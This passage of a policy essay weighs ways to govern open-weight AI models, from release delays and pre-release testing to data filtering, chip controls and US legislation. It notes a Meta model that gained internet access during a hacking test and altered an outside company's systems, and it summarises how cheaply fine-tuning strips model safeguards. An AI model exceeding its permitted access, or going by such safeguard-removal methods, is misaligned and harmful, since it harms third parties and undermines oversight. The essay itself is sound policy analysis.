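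The compromise has a sensible basis, because by the time an open model reaches some level of ability, people have used closed models of that level for months, and their developers could have withdrawn them if something had gone badly wrong. But a fixed delay may add little to the existing gap. Suppose nobody could publish an open model until six months after a closed one first showed the same abilities. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, the wait would have ended on 7 October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, so the rule would have delayed it by roughly five or six weeks, and only if it had applied to Z.ai, a Chinese company.

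A government could instead allow release once defenders had made enough progress, for example when most hospitals had installed the important repairs. That would be a better test of whether release is safe, but some of those repairs may take years.

AI Frontiers objects that any such rule leaves everyone renting AI from a handful of companies, which it calls digital feudalism. A hospital or regulator that has a model's weights can check it for hidden faults before relying on it, adapt it to local needs and keep confidential data on its own machines. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Under the rule, users could still adapt last year's model, so those whose work needs the best one would lose most.

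The rule also lets the leading closed developers control when others can release open models. An open model counts as behind the frontier only if a closed developer has a better one, so a leader that kept its best work secret would hold back open developers.

The article would permit open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also judged that the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The hacking results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date, though it is still arguable for biology. Waiting for confident evidence is a good policy when a maker can recall its product, but published weights can't be recalled, so the evidence may arrive too late to use.

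### Tests and staged access before publication

Testing before publication is the last chance to change a model or cancel its release. Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open only as evidence of its safety improves. When they wrote in 2025, developers had no common standard, so one company could publish a model that another would have judged too dangerous.

Staged access supplements tests with practical experience. A developer might first offer the model through its own service, then give the weights to vetted testers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turned up. Casper and colleagues note that the early stages let a developer watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans. Z.ai did something like this with GLM-5.3, but the two weeks it allowed left little time to learn from the partners' experience.

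MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that openness should not excuse a developer from testing. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access during a hacking test because of a contractor's mistake, and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which MacCarthy considers no reason to test it less strictly.

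MacCarthy argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models as well as open ones, in answer to the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers will remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a supporting experiment in which researchers compromised OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

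This doesn't make open and closed models equivalent, because OpenAI can inspect what people send to its fine-tuning service, or shut the service down. But the objection is a good reason for testers to remove an open model's safeguards before judging how dangerous it is, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If the model is dangerous without its safeguards, the developer has to change it, delay its release or keep it closed.

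Whoever sets the standard that a model must meet before release gains power. AI Frontiers accepts outside tests before release, provided that the developer shares the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI and explains its decision, but it wouldn't give those bodies a veto. Without a veto, they have less power to abuse, but the tests also offer less protection, because a determined developer could publish an alarming report and still release the model. A veto would risk regulatory capture by the closed companies.

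Waiting a few weeks for testing does little harm to honest users. The burden is greater for small developers, who would have to pay for an evaluation without the revenue of a company like Anthropic. Public funding for the tests would remove most of that burden.

### Building protection into the weights

Anyone who runs an open model can switch off a separate filter, so lasting protection has to be built into the weights. Training a model to refuse doesn't provide that protection. Gomes cites an AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic goal is to make removing them so laborious that few attackers succeed.

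One promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered material about biological threats. They then tried to add the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models resisted this well for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

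For an attacker, finding the right text is harder than getting enough computing power. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. But a beginner may not know what text to look for.

The filtering itself was cheap. Casper and colleagues report that it used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. They and O'Brien's team describe several limits:

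- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by letting it search the web.
- Results vary with the details. When OpenAI's researchers applied one version of filtering to gpt-oss, it was ineffective.
- Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.
- A developer may find out that a filter failed only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

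Hacking is an especially awkward case because the same knowledge helps people break into programs and repair them. Moonshot removed hacking data before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which presumably also made the model less useful to defenders who download it. Biology has a similar overlap, but most AI users don't need advanced virology, so removing it affects only a small group, who could apply for supervised access to a closed model.

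Of the technical measures, filtering training data holds up best once a model is published, because every copy keeps the protection. It also gives nobody power over users, but it needs wide adoption. If nine developers filter and a tenth doesn't, an attacker will download the tenth model or use its answers to train one of the others.

### Chips, hosting companies and DNA suppliers

Some measures control what people need to use a model rather than the model itself. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

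Restricting access to advanced chips is the most obvious such policy. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a large gap in its chip rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips covered by US export controls if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A Chinese developer that could not buy the chips might otherwise have rented time on them in Malaysia. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

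Rules like these can slow the training of the next open model and make large models more expensive to run, but they don't affect small models that run on a laptop. Smugglers can evade them. Gomes describes a network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months. The rules also add to an already extreme concentration of computing power. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has about 15%. Researchers in Brazil are now also disadvantaged by a dispute between two other countries.

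Gomes would rather build controls into the chips and leave the weights open. A chip could keep a tamper-proof record of training runs, or refuse to run very large jobs that nobody had approved. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. He acknowledges that many older chips lack these features, and that using hardware to monitor its owners threatens civil liberties. Whoever ran such a system would also have a great deal of power, so the proposal shifts the gatekeeper problem from AI companies to chip makers and an international agency.

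Hosting companies are easier to regulate. MacCarthy notes that a US ban on a dangerous open model could apply to Hugging Face, where most people download weights, and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He compares such a ban to gun control, which saves lives even though some criminals evade it. The comparison is fair for a model like Kimi K3, which needs a data-centre server, but less fair for a model that fits on a memory stick, because copying it costs nothing. Attackers can also get weights from foreign hosts or from one another.

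Suppliers of synthetic DNA control a physical step that no downloaded file can replace. If a supplier checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, the check works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. It gives the supplier very little power over AI and adds some paperwork for honest biologists. But customers who are refused can try another supplier, just as they can try another AI company, so nearly every supplier has to take part. The check also doesn't help against hacking, which requires no comparable physical ingredient.

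### Restrictions that move use out of sight

Gomes mainly argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may make matters worse, because demand moves to hidden use, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where auditors see less. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* similarly predicts that broader controls could send activity to countries with laxer rules and make it harder to see where models go.

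Gomes supports this with the chip smuggling and with a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders. Of their organisations, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions, but not how many do. Pasting a report into a forbidden chatbot also takes much less effort than setting up an illegal server.

The number of users a ban removes matters less than which users remain. In the earlier illustration, where each user has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, a ban that randomly removed all but a hundred thousand of a model's million users would lower the yearly chance of an attack from 63% to 9.5%. If every would-be attacker were among the hundred thousand who stayed, the chance would still be 63%, and investigators would have fewer records to work from.

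Nobody monitors models on private computers, so a ban cannot reduce visibility there. The argument that a ban reduces visibility applies best to open models that people use through hosting companies, which can keep logs and comply with court orders. Most people who use the largest open models do so through these companies.

Gomes proposes pairing restrictions with monitored, subsidised access. Honest users who had relied on the open model would then have an alternative, and those who still went offshore would be a smaller group that warranted more suspicion. This addresses cost but leaves the provider of the monitored service in control, so reducing the concentration of power would also require several providers or a right of appeal.

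### What existing and proposed laws cover

American export controls have mostly not covered published weights. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the controls the Biden administration issued in January 2025 applied to the weights of some large closed models but excluded open-weight ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order worked on Fable only because Anthropic was still running it.

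A government could ban its own developers from publishing model weights. An article in Just Security argues against using export controls to do this. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about domestic misuse, according to the article. In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

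The European Union regulates open models more directly. Its AI Act exempts openly licensed models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The accompanying voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, as Özcan and colleagues note. It therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

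People who modify a model may escape the Act's duties for developers. Gomes explains that a modifier takes on these duties only if the modification is significant, which the Commission judges mainly by the computing power used. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing power. The person who does it may still be liable under other laws, such as the EU's revised rules on defective products, if they can be found.

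The US government reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that it finalised in August 2026. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by American companies, while MacCarthy reads it as covering Chinese models too. The framework's text would settle this, but the White House had still not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

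Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies had read the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Open-source developers are exempt from the review, but they have to guess at rules that may later apply to them. Judging by the evidence about hacking, the framework has its priorities backwards, because it tests models that their developers can withdraw and skips models that nobody can withdraw.

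#### The House report on Chinese models

Congress has treated Chinese open models mainly as a foreign dependency. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report that compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from.

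In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the chairmen’s main recommendations are an American open-weight programme, a list of the models inside each product, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

These measures would reduce the risk that a Chinese developer influences American systems, but would do much less about misuse. The report's example of misuse is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial firms in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American contractors wouldn't have hindered that attacker.

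The proposed American programme may increase misuse if it succeeds, since a strong American open model is as easy to strip of its safeguards as a Chinese one. But it would give users an alternative to both Chinese models and closed American ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the government pays for such models, it can require filtered training data and tests before release.

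#### The three bills

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which was yet law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

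| Bill | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast abilities grow |

Approval before release matters more for open weights than for closed models, because an emergency order can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The SAFE AI Act would provide for both approval and emergency orders, with evaluators testing models before developers deploy them. The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the Act's other provisions would start only after 18 months. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of open models in that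 time.

The same bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule is fairly easy to apply to a company that runs its own model. With an open model, a court would have to decide whether the developer or whoever modified the model was at fault, and AI Frontiers fears that this uncertainty alone will discourage developers from releasing open models. That concern would be smaller if the law made developers liable only for the model as they released it.

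The bills would also give a lot of power to the Commerce Department, which issued the unexplained June order. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises due process and "targeted" emergency authority. Developers would be safer if the department had to publish its reasons and they could get a quick appeal in court.

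### Foreign developers and the talks with China

A country can punish companies that have staff, property or customers within its reach. Congress can therefore stop Meta from publishing a model, but if Moonshot publishes one from Beijing, the US can act only against Moonshot's American business and the companies that host or use the model. The EU's AI Act formally covers foreign developers who offer models in the EU, but it has the same practical weakness, because a developer that gives its weights away may have little to lose in Europe.

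Governments can put pressure on intermediaries, such as the companies that host models. Lawfare reports that liability for hosting Chinese models is under discussion and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions, which would immediately affect many American companies. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

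If the United States restricts only its own developers of open models, it may achieve very little. According to another article in Just Security, this would probably leave Chinese progress unaffected and turn the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most universities and many governments can't train a frontier model or afford to depend wholly on closed ones, so they will build on whatever open models are available. The risk of misuse would stay about the same, and the United States would have less influence over the safeguards in those models.

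So far, the limits on Chinese model releases have come from China. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing could cut off the supply of new weights far more easily than Washington could, and might do so for its own commercial or military reasons.

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would work better than either country's rules alone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrow agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not cover the release of models. New discussions on AI safety were due to begin in September 2026, and Hall reported that Donald Trump and Xi were expected to discuss the subject when they met that month.

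MacCarthy would have the United States and China start with a few technical dangers that threaten both countries, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The two governments already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that trade in child abuse images, despite their trade disputes. He also thinks the United States gave up leverage when it exempted open models from its review. If every model had to pass the same tests to enter the American market, Chinese developers would have a reason to want common standards.

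The two countries could agree that neither will publish an untested model above some level of hacking or biological ability. This rule would cover the developers closest to the frontier today, and it would be easier to check than a limit on secret research because anyone can see when a model is published. It would not affect weights already in circulation, and other countries may eventually train equally capable models.

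The table compares the proposals by the three questions.

| Proposal | Does it still work once many parties have the model? | Whom does it give power to? | What does it cost legitimate users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Mostly not; only chip controls remain | Governments and a few trusted developers | Dependence on closed models |
| Open release only behind the frontier | No, but it delays the spread | Leading closed developers | No weights for the best models |
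| Tests and staged access before publication | No; they work only before release | Testers, and any regulator with a veto | Usually weeks of delay; higher costs for small developers |
| Filtering training data | Largely, unless unfiltered models are as good | Nobody in particular | Less help in the filtered fields |
| Chip controls | Partly; they slow new models and large-scale use | The US government and chip suppliers | Scarcer computing, especially abroad |
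| Rules for hosting companies | Partly, for models too big for private machines | Governments and large hosts | Loss of cheap hosted models |
| DNA-order screening | Yes, if nearly all suppliers take part | DNA suppliers, over biology only | Paperwork and some delay |
| Monitored, subsidised access | Partly; it keeps honest users in view | Whoever runs the service | Loss of privacy |
| Bars on Chinese models in federal work and infrastructure | Yes against dependence; hardly against misuse | The US government and American developers | Higher prices |
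| General resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes, but slowly | Nobody in particular | Public spending and the work of upgrading |
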